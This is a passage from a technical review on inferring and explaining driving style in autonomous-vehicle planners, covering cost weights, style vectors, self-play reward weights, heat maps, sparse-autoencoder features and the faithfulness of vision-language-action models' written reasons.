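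| "We are very late, please be quick" | 9 | 2 | 20 | 3.52 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The weights changed much as a person would expect, but often without the expected change in driving. Doubling the target speed and more than halving the weight against acceleration made the hurried car less than 1% faster than the normal one. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues say the surrounding traffic, which was the same in every run, limited the speed. The conservative car accelerated and braked as much as the hurried one. The settings for a dizzy passenger penalised acceleration and fast steering more heavily than the normal settings, but produced slightly more acceleration and faster steering.

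The planner samples its paths at random and the figures come from a single merge, so the smallest differences may be chance. The steering rate rose clearly for the hurried passenger, and the speeds would probably have differed too on an emptier road. But a researcher trying to infer driving style from this merge could hardly have told the hurried driver from the normal one by speed, or from the conservative one by acceleration.

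A second test shows why one set of weights may not suit even a single manoeuvre. A car on a ramp had to yield to another vehicle and then join the main road. With weights chosen for caution, it yielded safely but then accelerated slowly. With weights chosen for a clear road, it accelerated well but collided while yielding. The researchers got it to yield safely and accelerate well by switching from the cautious weights to the clear-road weights during the merge. This switch does not indicate a change in the passenger's character.

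### Weights that change within a chosen style

*Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this switching automatic. The user picks an aggressive, normal or conservative style. The planner is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a path. At each step, it nudges the path away from collisions and towards a desired speed, and two weights determine how much each goal counts.

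Formulas recalculate both weights as the scene changes. The collision weight rises when other road users are near, when the car is approaching them quickly and when the road curves. The speed weight rises when traffic is light or the car is far from its desired speed. Suppose the two weights are equal when the car ahead is 40 metres away. At 10 metres, with everything else unchanged, the collision weight is four times as large, and its share of the total rises from 50% to 80%.

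In one of the researchers' examples, a car in the aggressive style lowered its speed weight before a corner and raised it again on the way out. In another, a car in the normal style raised its speed weight as the road opened up. Someone who compared the two weights at the wrong moment could easily mistake each style for the other. Within a style, the label that the network receives and the desired speed stay the same. The aggressive style's desired speed, for example, is 10% above the limit.

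The resulting styles differ less than their names suggest. On the *StyleDrive* benchmark, the conservative setting scored 95.0 for time to collision, compared with 92.1 for normal and 91.9 for aggressive. It scored lowest for progress, at 81.5, while the aggressive and normal settings scored almost the same (84.1 and 84.2). The benchmark adjusts these scores to the requested style, so they measure how well the car met that style's standard and only indirectly measure how it drove.

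### Style vectors

Zheng and colleagues control driving style without any cost weights. They used six existing planners as teachers. For each teacher, they trained a small add-on that shifts the internal signals of a shared network so that the network drives more like that teacher. They call this shift a style vector. An engineer can apply it at any strength from 0 to 1, or blend several vectors, without retraining the network.

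To measure the results, they introduced the Style Alignment Score. It first discards paths that fail checks on safety and progress. For each remaining measure, such as peak braking, it then calculates

z = (planner's median − human median) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the medians across the human recordings, the shared network and the six teachers. If a planner's peak braking is 1 metre per second squared above the human figure and σ is 0.5, then z is 2. The harshness and closeness scores average z over their respective measures, with the sign reversed for closeness. Human driving scores 0 by definition. The scores would change if the researchers added another planner, because σ would change.

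The vectors controlled how harshly the planner drove well overall. The harshest teacher's vector raised peak acceleration from 0.53 to 2.66 metres per second squared, and the smoothest teacher's vector lowered it to 0.24. But the effect was uneven across the dial. With the harshest teacher's vector, the first quarter of the dial raised the harshness score by only 0.06 and the third quarter by 1.28.

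The network did not match the teachers in closeness, which matters more for judging aggression. All six teachers left larger gaps than the human drivers, but the network left smaller gaps than the human drivers when steered by the teachers' vectors. Zheng and colleagues say it remains open whether closeness can be controlled separately.

Different settings also produced nearly the same style. An equal blend of the teachers GoalFlow and GTRS scored 1.04 for harshness and 2.20 for closeness, and an equal blend of GoalFlow and TransFuser scored 1.05 and 2.12. An engineer who chooses either blend knows what style to expect, but nobody could tell from the scores which blend the car was using.

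### Why a setting can't simply be read back

To control how a car drives, an engineer needs each setting to produce a known kind of driving. Inferring the setting from the driving also requires knowing that no other setting would have produced the same driving. Researchers can check this using agents with randomised reward weights, because the agents' true weights are known.

The best-known system of this kind is GIGAFLOW (2025), which trains a driving policy by self-play: one policy controls all the cars in a simulation and learns by trial and error. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that the training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The reward is a weighted sum of terms for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that each car gets random reward weights at the start of a run, and the policy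 receives them as an input. *CounterPlay* (2026) notes that the same network can then drive cautiously or assertively on demand.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller models in a similar way on a map of Tartu in Estonia and recorded how behaviour varied with the weights. The results differed from one weight to another:

- **Leaving the road.** The penalty weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cars with very low weights hit the road edge more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference. A car that stays on the road could have any weight in the upper three quarters of the range.
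- **Collisions.** Cars with a weight below 0.1 took part in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of pairs of cars include one. A careful car can still crash if the other driver is careless.
- **Position in the lane.** Each car had a preferred offset of up to 30 centimetres from the lane centre. The cars drove close to their preferred offsets, except near the right-hand limit, where there may not have been enough room.

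An observer can infer a car's lane offset with some confidence, because each value produces its own visible behaviour, but can't do the same for its collision weight. A crash raises the probability that the car's collision weight is below 0.1 from 10% to only about 30%, judging from these figures and the 8% of collisions in which both cars had such a weight. Even after a crash, then, the driver is more likely than not to have a higher weight. A few minutes of uneventful driving would provide much less evidence.

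A high weight can also fail to produce the behaviour its name suggests. In tests with every penalty at its maximum, a Tartu model sometimes used the oncoming lane to drive around a red light. The red-light penalty applied only to crossing a line that didn't extend across that lane.

These models drove clearly worse than GIGAFLOW on standard benchmarks, so better training might change some of the patterns, but the models would still not be human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can diverge from human behaviour. A researcher who learned exactly how weights affect simulated cars would still have to show that people's driving depends on weights in the same way.

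### Whether people recognise the difference

The steering studies measured motion, and none of them reports asking people to judge the style. The "human" in the Style Alignment Score refers to recorded human paths. In the system of Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the dizzy passenger had to approve a description of a ride with gentler turns and no sudden acceleration. That approval doesn't show that the passenger noticed a gentler ride, and the measurements in the merge don't show that the ride was gentler.

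In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues used a driving simulator to study people's judgements of driving style. Participants tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, in a style they believed was their own. Their preferences also depended on the driving scenario.

This complicates the fourth premise. If a planner copied a driver's weights perfectly, the driver might reject the result as too aggressive and not recognise it as their own. A driver's statement that a car "drives like me" may show only that the car matches their self-image. However, the premise requires people to tell two other drivers apart, and people who misjudge their own style may still be good at that.

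The size of the differences gives some idea of when people could recognise a driving style. Zheng and colleagues produced peak accelerations as low as 0.24 and as high as 2.66 metres per second squared. These extremes are well below and well above the 1.46 that Sheng and colleagues count as high, so a passenger would very likely notice the difference. Speeds of 3.50 and 3.52 metres per second are surely indistinguishable, even though the weights that produced them were very different.

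The names of driving modes in production cars could also influence what people notice. A passenger who has selected Tesla's "Mad Max" mode expects bold driving and may see an ordinary lane change as bold, so raters should not be told the mode's name.

To test whether people recognise the style, researchers could show raters two drives through the same scene, planned with different weights, and ask which driver is more aggressive. Raters who guessed would be right about half the time, so about 60 correct answers in 100 independent comparisons would be needed to reject guessing at the usual 5% level. Some raters should sit in a moving vehicle or simulator, because they can't feel acceleration in a video. The researchers would also have to repeat the test in bends, queues and merges, since people may be able to tell two styles apart on an open road but not in traffic.

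## Explaining black-box driving models after training

Raters can judge any car they can watch, including one that runs on a black-box model and has no cost weights to compare with their answers. To explain such a model after training, researchers draw heat maps over its camera images, search its internal signals for recognisable patterns, or read the written explanations that some models produce alongside their planned paths. Any of these methods could help an engineer find a fault. To reveal a driving style, though, an explanation would have to show a trade-off between the model's aims that holds from one scene to the next.

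### Heat maps and attention maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that affected a network's output. One method calculates, for each pixel, how much the planned speed would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Another uses attention, a step in which the network gives each region of the image a share of influence, with the shares adding up to 1. Laying those shares over the camera image produces an attention map. Kim and Canny presented an early version for cars in 2017, in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*.

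In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used a third method, relevance propagation, which works backwards from the score of the chosen path. If two signals contributed 4 and 2 to a score of 6, the first gets two thirds of the relevance and the second one third. The program then divides each share among the signals in the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels.

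A heat map can look plausible and still be wrong. People expect the car ahead to be highlighted, and a method that only picked out sharp edges would often highlight it. One check is to replace the network's trained parameters with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. Some widely used heat maps fail checks like this.

Even a map that passes shows only where information came from, not how the network used it. Motzkus and Bernhard add that a network may respond to the weather, the lighting or the layout of the whole scene, none of which has a specific location to highlight, or to the car's own speed, which isn't in the image. In one of the two planners they studied, the design of the image-processing layers also tended to brighten the centre of the map, regardless of what was there.

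Tracing influence back to the inputs is more useful for finding out what a planner ignores. Motzkus and Bernhard found that removing the rear camera from the other planner, iPad, changed none of the internal signals they examined, and that the camera had no measurable influence on the output. A planner that doesn't use its rear camera can hardly take account of a driver close behind. But we can't infer from this how much weight it would give that driver if it did use the camera.

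The same limit applies to the car in front. Suppose one model follows at a headway of 1 second and another at 2 seconds. Both have to locate the car ahead to keep their distance, so both could produce the same map, with that car in bright red. Yet an onlooker would call one car pushy and the other relaxed.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Heat maps leave out what the network represents internally. At any stage, a network holds a list of numbers, its activations, and each number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few recurring patterns:

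x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a pattern, and each z is the strength of that pattern in the current scene. Training adjusts the patterns to make the sum as close as possible to x, while a rule keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers then look at the scenes in which a pattern is strongest and give it a name, such as "car ahead". They call these patterns features, but unlike the features of a cost function, such as jerk, which an engineer defines before training, these are given their meaning afterwards.

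The same activations can be broken down into patterns in more than one way. Activations of (3, 3) could be 3 of (1, 0) plus 3 of (0, 1), or about 4.2 of the single pattern (0.71, 0.71). A rule that allows only one active pattern will favour the second description. Motzkus and Bernhard trained 12 sparse autoencoders on one planner, with between 64 and 1,024 internal features. The larger ones tended to spread information about the car's speed and route over many features, and the smallest ones mixed separate things together. The researchers settled on 256 features. As with cost weights, what a reader finds depends partly on choices made in the fitting.

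### Internal features of an end-to-end planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) applied this method to their own planner. The planner takes in the front camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. Like the candidate-scoring planners described earlier, it proposes paths, in this case 50 five-second ones, and picks the one with the lowest score. But its score comes from a neural network trained to predict how far each path would be from the human driver's, and contains no separate, readable terms for delay or closeness.

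Their sparse autoencoder had 384 internal features, of which at most 24 could be active at once. The researchers linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes, and four clusters emerged. The table describes the 50 scenes that activated each cluster most strongly, with speed and braking in standard deviations from the average scene:

| Features in cluster | Typical scenes | Speed | Braking |
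|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Straight on, slow or stopped | −1.04 | −0.52 |
| 36 | Slow left turns | −1.07 | +2.00 |
| 34 | Straight on, fast | +0.98 | −0.30 |
| 27 | Slow right turns | −1.04 | +1.12 |

When Gagvani and colleagues assigned every scene to its most active cluster, the cluster matched the route instruction in 98.3% of cases, although the program that formed the clusters had not used the instructions. This high figure partly reflects how many of the scenes were straight driving. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that 78% to 89% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right that often.

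The planner also receives the route instruction and the car's past speed as inputs. Finding them inside the network shows that it kept them, which it would have to do to turn the right way. To measure how much the camera added, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three instructions and two artificial speed histories, one stopped and one steady at about 6 metres per second. The instruction and the history, alone or together, accounted for 67% of the variation in the internal features. The image accounted for 14% alone and another 18.5% in combination with the other two. These shares would change with different test inputs, but the internal features clearly don't just copy the instruction and the speed.

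A car in the slow cluster may just be waiting at a red light, so calling that cluster "cautious" and the fast one "bold" would repeat the mistake in the *StyleDrive* labels.

### Editing the image and steering the network

Gagvani and colleagues tested what the internal features respond to by changing one thing in the camera image while keeping the past motion and the instruction fixed. An image-editing model turned 193 green lights red and 95 red lights green, and added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and a small group of internal features also changed sharply.

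Such a feature might help make the car stop, or it might merely accompany stopping. The researchers tested this by steering, which means artificially raising one internal feature while the rest of the planner runs as usual. Raising a feature that rises when the light turns red should make the car brake more, and raising one that falls should make it brake less. The direction was as expected in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the image edit and its steering effect was 0.172, so the response accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the steering effect. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that respond to the image don't have a clear effect on braking.

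Some individual features worked much better. Raising feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested, by an average of 0.7 standard deviations. But this feature belongs to the cluster for fast, straight driving. An engineer who named that cluster "bold" and turned up its features to make the car bolder would find that one of them made the car brake more.

A name based on when a feature is active can suggest the opposite of what the feature does. For 270 internal features, the researchers compared the driving behavior each one accompanied in ordinary scenes with the effect of raising it. Features that accompanied braking tended to cause braking when raised (correlation 0.43), but features that accompanied tighter curves tended, if anything, to straighten the path (correlation −0.29).

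All these tests were open-loop, meaning the planner produced a path but no car followed it and no traffic reacted. If a change adds a little braking to one path, the extra braking could build up over a minute of driving, or the planner could correct it in the next cycle.

This kind of analysis may also miss driving style for a more basic reason. A sparse autoencoder finds what varies from scene to scene, and the program that Gagvani and colleagues used subtracts a typical set of activations before it looks for patterns, but a driving habit stays the same across scenes. If a planner always keeps a short headway, that habit could come from how the network turns "car ahead" into a speed, and no internal feature would have to represent it. Finding it would probably require comparing networks that drive differently, which is how Zheng and colleagues obtained their style vectors.

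### Switching features off

The result closest to a caution setting comes from the other planner that Motzkus and Bernhard studied, GTRS. It is easier to analyse than most black-box models because it predicts separate scores for progress, collisions, lane keeping and traffic lights before combining them. The researchers measured how strongly each internal feature affected each of these scores, and picked out one that seemed harmful to several, together with two closely related ones. Then they set all three to zero and tested the planner again on a public benchmark, where higher is better on every measure:

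| Measure | Features on | Features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |

With the three features turned off, the car made less progress and kept out of danger more often, much as it would with a higher closeness weight. Motzkus and Bernhard describe its behaviour as more conservative. Inserting the sparse autoencoder had lowered the planner's overall score from 0.524, but turning off the three features raised it above 0.524.

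The largest gain, however, was in staying on the drivable area. A car that leaves the road less often is more competent, so it isn't clear how much of the lost progress reflects caution and how much comes from no longer cutting across places where it shouldn't drive. The researchers chose the features for their harmful effects, not because they recognised boldness in them. Setting features to zero also compares only two settings, so it doesn't show whether half strength would produce a moderately cautious car, or how many seconds of delay the planner trades for an extra second of gap.

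The feature names are uncertain here too. Several features were active when a car was ahead, and they affected all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network had learned a correlation, since cars often stop close behind one another at lights. The network may therefore use a feature named "car ahead" partly as a sign of a red light.

Driving world models, which predict how a scene will develop as well as what the car should do, contain similar internal features. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined three of these models in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*. Their method lets one feature span neighbouring parts of the image, since a road covers far more of the image than a traffic light. They also annotated 300 images with the positions of cars, roads and lights, so they could check the features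 against these labels rather than rely on a researcher's impression.

In this check, reproducing a network's activations accurately didn't guarantee meaningful features. One type of sparse autoencoder reproduced the activations slightly less well than another but scored higher on the tests of meaning (0.567 against 0.540). Even the best single features from any method for locating cars, large vehicles, roads and traffic lights scored only about 0.35 on average, where 1 means no missed areas and no false alarms.

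Tao and colleagues then took two scenes in which one of the models would have caused a collision. Strengthening a feature linked to cars made the model approach more slowly and avoid a truck in the first scene, and removing a feature linked to roads had the same effect in the second. Both edits worked with three random seeds. But the researchers had searched for edits that worked in exactly these scenes. The first edit was also about ten times as large as the activations it altered, and the second about two and a half times as large. Edits this large push the network far from its normal state, so they show that the features can affect braking, but not that the model ordinarily relies on them to decide how close to drive.

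### Written reasons

Vision-language-action models can provide an explanation in words. Before outputting a path, such a model may write "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." The sentence uses words a passenger would use, and nobody has to name one of the model's internal features to understand it. In their NVIDIA survey of 171 papers, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that written language was still the most common form of reasoning in driving models. They warn that text may look like reasoning even when a separate part of the model produced the path.

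A model's text can match its planned path without having influenced it. For example, a red light could lead the model to write "slow down" and, independently, to plan a slower path. Text can also influence the path but describe it badly. Researchers therefore test separately for two properties that a faithful reason needs: consistency, meaning that the words fit the path, and dependence, meaning that different words would have led to a different path.

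#### Changing the words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested dependence in four models: AutoVLA, ORION, and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. They let each model write its reason, replaced the text, and had the model plan again from the same images. They tried five replacements:

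- no text at all
- meaningless filler of the same length
- a decision taken from another scene
- a rewritten decision, such as "nudge right" in place of "nudge left"
- a standard sentence that negates the decision, for example by declaring the road clear

A network may react to a change of wording even when it doesn't change the meaning. The researchers therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reason, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase from the effect of the edit. A shift of half a metre could be large for one model and small for another, so they compared the result with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres, a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres and blanking the cameras moves it by 3 metres, the effect of the change in meaning is 0.6 metres, or 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

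The table gives each effect as a percentage of the blanking effect, calculated from the average distances that Manalu and colleagues report. They tested AutoVLA on two datasets and used the second for Alpamayo as well.

| Model | No text | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten decision | Negated decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
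| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA and ORION depend on having some text in the usual place, but much less on what it means. Giving ORION the opposite instruction had no more effect than paraphrasing the original. Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern, since deleting its reason had almost no effect, but all three changes to the reason's meaning changed the path.

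Even for Alpamayo-1.5, the words had at most a fifth of the effect of the cameras. Still, rewriting the decisions moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing them did, which is not negligible. A small effect may also be desirable, because a safe model should brake when the images show a pedestrian on the crosswalk, even if the inserted text describes the road as clear. But if a model brakes regardless of the text, something other than the text is making it brake, so its usual sentence about the pedestrian does not fully explain why it stops.

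#### Comparing the words with the path

Manalu and colleagues tested whether models' paths matched their stated reasons when neither had been edited. They selected scenes in which a model's reason specified left or right, then checked whether the path ended to the left or right of the car's initial heading. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on the first dataset and 66 of 74 on the second. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would produce. The typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart, compared with 7 metres for AutoVLA on the first dataset.

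AutoVLA's text describes its path well, but the meaning of the text hardly affects the path. The two probably match because the model generates both from the same images and driving instructions. A passenger could use the text to predict a turn, but an engineer could not reliably change the path by correcting the text.

The figures for Alpamayo probably make it look less consistent than it is. A car can nudge left within its lane while the road bends right, so its path ends on the right. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, point out this problem and compare the path with the lane instead. They examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo-1.5 by hand and first judged whether each reason was reliable, meaning true to the scene, safe and logical. A third were not, mostly because they mentioned things that the cameras didn't show. The path carried out the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100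 reliable reasons, so only about half of all outputs had both a reliable reason and a matching path.

The reasons were least reliable for the maneuvers that would show driving style most clearly. Yu and colleagues accepted 40 of 52 reasons about following another car, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes, 6 of 13 about looking for a gap, 3 of 8 about yielding and 3 of 10 about accelerating to overtake. Some of these samples are tiny, and the researchers picked scenes for variety, so the rates don't describe ordinary driving. Still, anyone judging from the text whether Alpamayo-1.5 is pushy would be relying on its least reliable reasons.

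A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its path can warn that the path is unsafe. Yu and colleagues judged 27% of the mismatched paths unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. An automatic monitor could flag mismatches while the car is driving, but it would miss unsafe paths that match the stated reasons. Their monitor also raised many false alarms.

#### When words change the driving

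Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect of words on driving in *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber. They replaced the reasons Alpamayo-1.5 wrote for its driving on an empty simulated road. A reason that mentioned a stopped car shortened the planned distance over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres, one that mentioned a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the simulated car followed its plans for 5.9 seconds, the false mention of a car ahead left it 20 metres behind its normal position. Reinserting the model's own text did not change the planned path, so the replacement procedure did not cause these effects.

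In the same test on ORION, a reason taken from a moment when ORION had braked shortened its planned distance by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION's ordinary texts matched its speed changes better than Alpamayo's did. As with AutoVLA, a good match was little evidence that the meaning of the text affected the plan.

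The three studies of Alpamayo-1.5 are easier to reconcile if the text influences the model most when the images contain little. Nguyen and colleagues used an empty road and a simulator whose images were unfamiliar to the model, and they treat the effects they measured as upper limits. They also found that conspicuous objects in view limit the influence of the text. Manalu and colleagues used real scenes and found moderate effects. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave Alpamayo-1.5 reasons that called for contradictory behaviour and saw no change in its path, but they tested only one scene.

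Chembu and colleagues also compared 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The models' accuracy was almost unrelated to how closely their paths followed the human ones, with a correlation of −0.1. With 13 models, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5. A comparison between models also can't show whether any one model acts on what it writes. But the result suggests that a model that answers questions about a scene well doesn't necessarily drive well in it.

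The unequal effects in Uber's test matter more for driving style. Words about danger greatly slowed Alpamayo-1.5, but on the empty city street the call to accelerate made no measurable difference once the car was following its own plans. On a suburban road where the model kept stopping for obstacles that didn't exist, the same call got it to the end of the route in every trial. Words can evidently remove needless caution there, which is different from making the car drive boldly.

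#### What a reason leaves out

A faithful reason might still not reveal driving style. "Slow down for the car ahead" applies equally to a driver who keeps a 1-second headway and one who keeps a 2-second headway. In the unprotected left turn, a planner that accepts the 4-second gap and one that waits for the 9-second gap could both write "Wait for a gap in oncoming traffic". These reasons show what the car is responding to, but not how much of one goal it gives up for another.

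Researchers could look for the trade-off by showing a model many versions of the turn with gaps of different lengths, and recording the gap length at which its text switches from "wait" to "go". If the path switched at the same length, the text would be consistent with the path. If replacing "wait" with "go" changed the length at which the path switched, the path would also depend on the text. None of these studies reports such a test. The test would measure style from a series of choices, and the wording would add little to what the paths already show.

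Experiments that change the scene have so far tested only what the text mentions. Manalu and colleagues erased objects that a model had given as the reason for its plan, such as a stopped truck, then had the model generate a new reason and path. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the new paths didn't always follow the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same.

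### Training models to mean what they write

Developers can reward a model for writing reasons that fit its driving, but rewarding good paths alone doesn't reliably produce such reasons. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared versions of Alpamayo before and after further training on 200 scenes. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

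They then trained a separate driving model using a critic network they named Pinocchio. The driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, and then outputs a path. Pinocchio checks whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. The reward combines Pinocchio's confidence in each of these five links with a penalty for how far the path is from the human's.

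On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model had not trained, the results were:

| Training | Outputs with all five links consistent | Path fits justification | Average distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

The consistency reward raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 percentage points compared with training for accurate paths alone. It also increased the distance from the human path by 0.155 metres, or 3.7%. On 15,000 American scenes, the gain in consistency was similar and the distance increased by 3%. This loss of accuracy may be acceptable for an explanation that a passenger will read, though nearly four in ten outputs still contained a contradiction.

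Google's Gemini model produced the labels that Pinocchio learned from and also scored the final results, so the measured improvement depends on Gemini's judgment. Human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini in a sample of 100 outputs, but any mistake Gemini makes regularly could affect both the training and the test.

Foutter and colleagues prove that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness under their strict definition. A model could work out its path directly from the images and learn to write text that fits. It would earn the same reward as a model that follows its own reasoning, because their outputs would be the same. Telling them apart would require an intervention, such as the wording changes Manalu and colleagues made.

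To see whether consistency helps in rare situations, the researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 German scenes. Their model produced an appropriate verbal response and an appropriate path, with the two linked, in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the percentages correspond to about five scenes against three. Like the main results, these come from open-loop tests, which don't show whether the car would have avoided the hazard.

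This training also would not teach a model to describe its style. Pinocchio checks manoeuvres from a fixed list, with entries such as "yield" and "follow lead vehicle". A car that yields at the last moment and one that slows down early have both yielded, so both could receive the maximum consistency score.

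## Weights compared with after-the-fact explanations

Suppose the car in the left-turn scene takes the 4-second gap, and an onlooker asks why it took that gap and whether it is an aggressive driver. The first row of the table is for a planner whose three weights are all 1, and the other rows are for a black-box model.

| Approach | Why this gap? | An aggressive driver? | What would prove the answers wrong |
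|---|---|---|---|
| Cost weights | Going cost 9, while waiting would have cost 11 or 19 | The planner trades one second of gap for one second of waiting, which may or may not be unusual | The car still goes at a closeness weight above 2, or people see nothing bold in its driving |
| Heat map | The oncoming cars influenced the path most | No answer | The path stays the same when an engineer moves those cars closer in the image |
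| Internal feature | A feature named "clear gap" was active | No answer, unless the feature changes how short a gap the car accepts | The car still goes with the feature switched off |
| Written reason | "The gap is long enough to cross" | No answer, or a label such as "assertive" | The car still goes after an engineer replaces the reason with its opposite |

The weights give the fullest answer to the first question because the planner compared alternatives. Waiting for the 6-second gap would have lowered discomfort by 1 and closeness by 2, but added 5 seconds of delay. The weights also partly answer the second question, since the planner applies the same trade-off at every turn. Whether that trade-off is aggressive still depends on what other drivers accept and on what people see.

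For a human driver, the weights are a hypothesis about how the person makes choices, rather than part of the mechanism as they are in a planner. They are much weaker evidence because nobody can change them and repeat the turn, and because other sets of weights would explain the same choice.

### Faithfulness, coverage, stability and ease

When a planner picks the lowest-scoring path from a list, its weights faithfully explain the choice because the planner uses them to make it. They don't explain how the list was produced or the effect of any filters. An engineer has to test whether the other three kinds of explanation are faithful, for example by adjusting an internal feature or replacing a written reason.

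A heat map or written reason explains one event. A thousand of them would show how often a model responds to oncoming traffic, but not how short a gap it accepts. An internal feature covers many scenes, though a habit that never varies may not appear as a feature. Fixed weights cover every decision the planner makes, while weights fitted to recordings of a person's driving cover only the kinds of situation recorded.

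When researchers have to infer an explanation, it matters whether a different method would give a different one. In the earlier example, one recording of one driver gave closeness weights from −0.28 to 0.92, depending on the fitting rules. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes divide the same information into different features. Heat maps and written reasons need no separate fit, but different heat-map methods may highlight different regions. Further training can also improve a model's paths while its written reasons get worse.

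A written reason is the easiest to understand, a list of internal features is probably the hardest, and weights fall in between. A reader can compare a few weights quickly but needs the units, the feature definitions and the other weights to interpret any of them.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read directly, so that they don't have to choose between these explanations. She mainly criticizes explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the original. If the simpler model imitated the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the simpler model must be wrong in some cases. A user who knows that it is right 90% of the time still doesn't know which cases it gets wrong.

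An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly while using different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that the tool depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so ProPublica could have got the same formula even if COMPAS never used race.

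Other explanations may be accurate but too incomplete to be useful. Rudin shows two attention maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical, so neither explains why the network would choose one label over the other.

Her argument would be weaker if readable models were much less accurate, but she denies that they have to be. When the data consist of naturally meaningful features, she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and interpreting the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. Three rules about age, sex and past offences predict new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests banning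 black boxes in some high-stakes uses if an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring their sellers to report how well readable models perform.

This argument supports planners with readable cost functions, but it also counts against reading a human driver's style from fitted weights, because the person is then the black box and the cost function is the second model that imitates them. If that cost function can represent a driver's hurry only as a low concern for safety, reading style from its weights can lead to a mistake much like the COMPAS one.

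Rudin's first point has a limit, though, because an explanation of one event doesn't have to imitate the whole model. If changing a traffic light from red to green makes a stopped car go, the red light was a cause of its stopping, even if nobody can explain the rest of its driving.

### Short lists of weights on unreadable features

One reply to Rudin is that a model can have a short list of weights and still be hard to understand. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, a network of about 40 million parameters that proposes paths from camera images. A second part of the network predicts six scores for each path, including scores for collisions, progress and comfort. The user can change the weights on these scores to get safer or faster driving without retraining.

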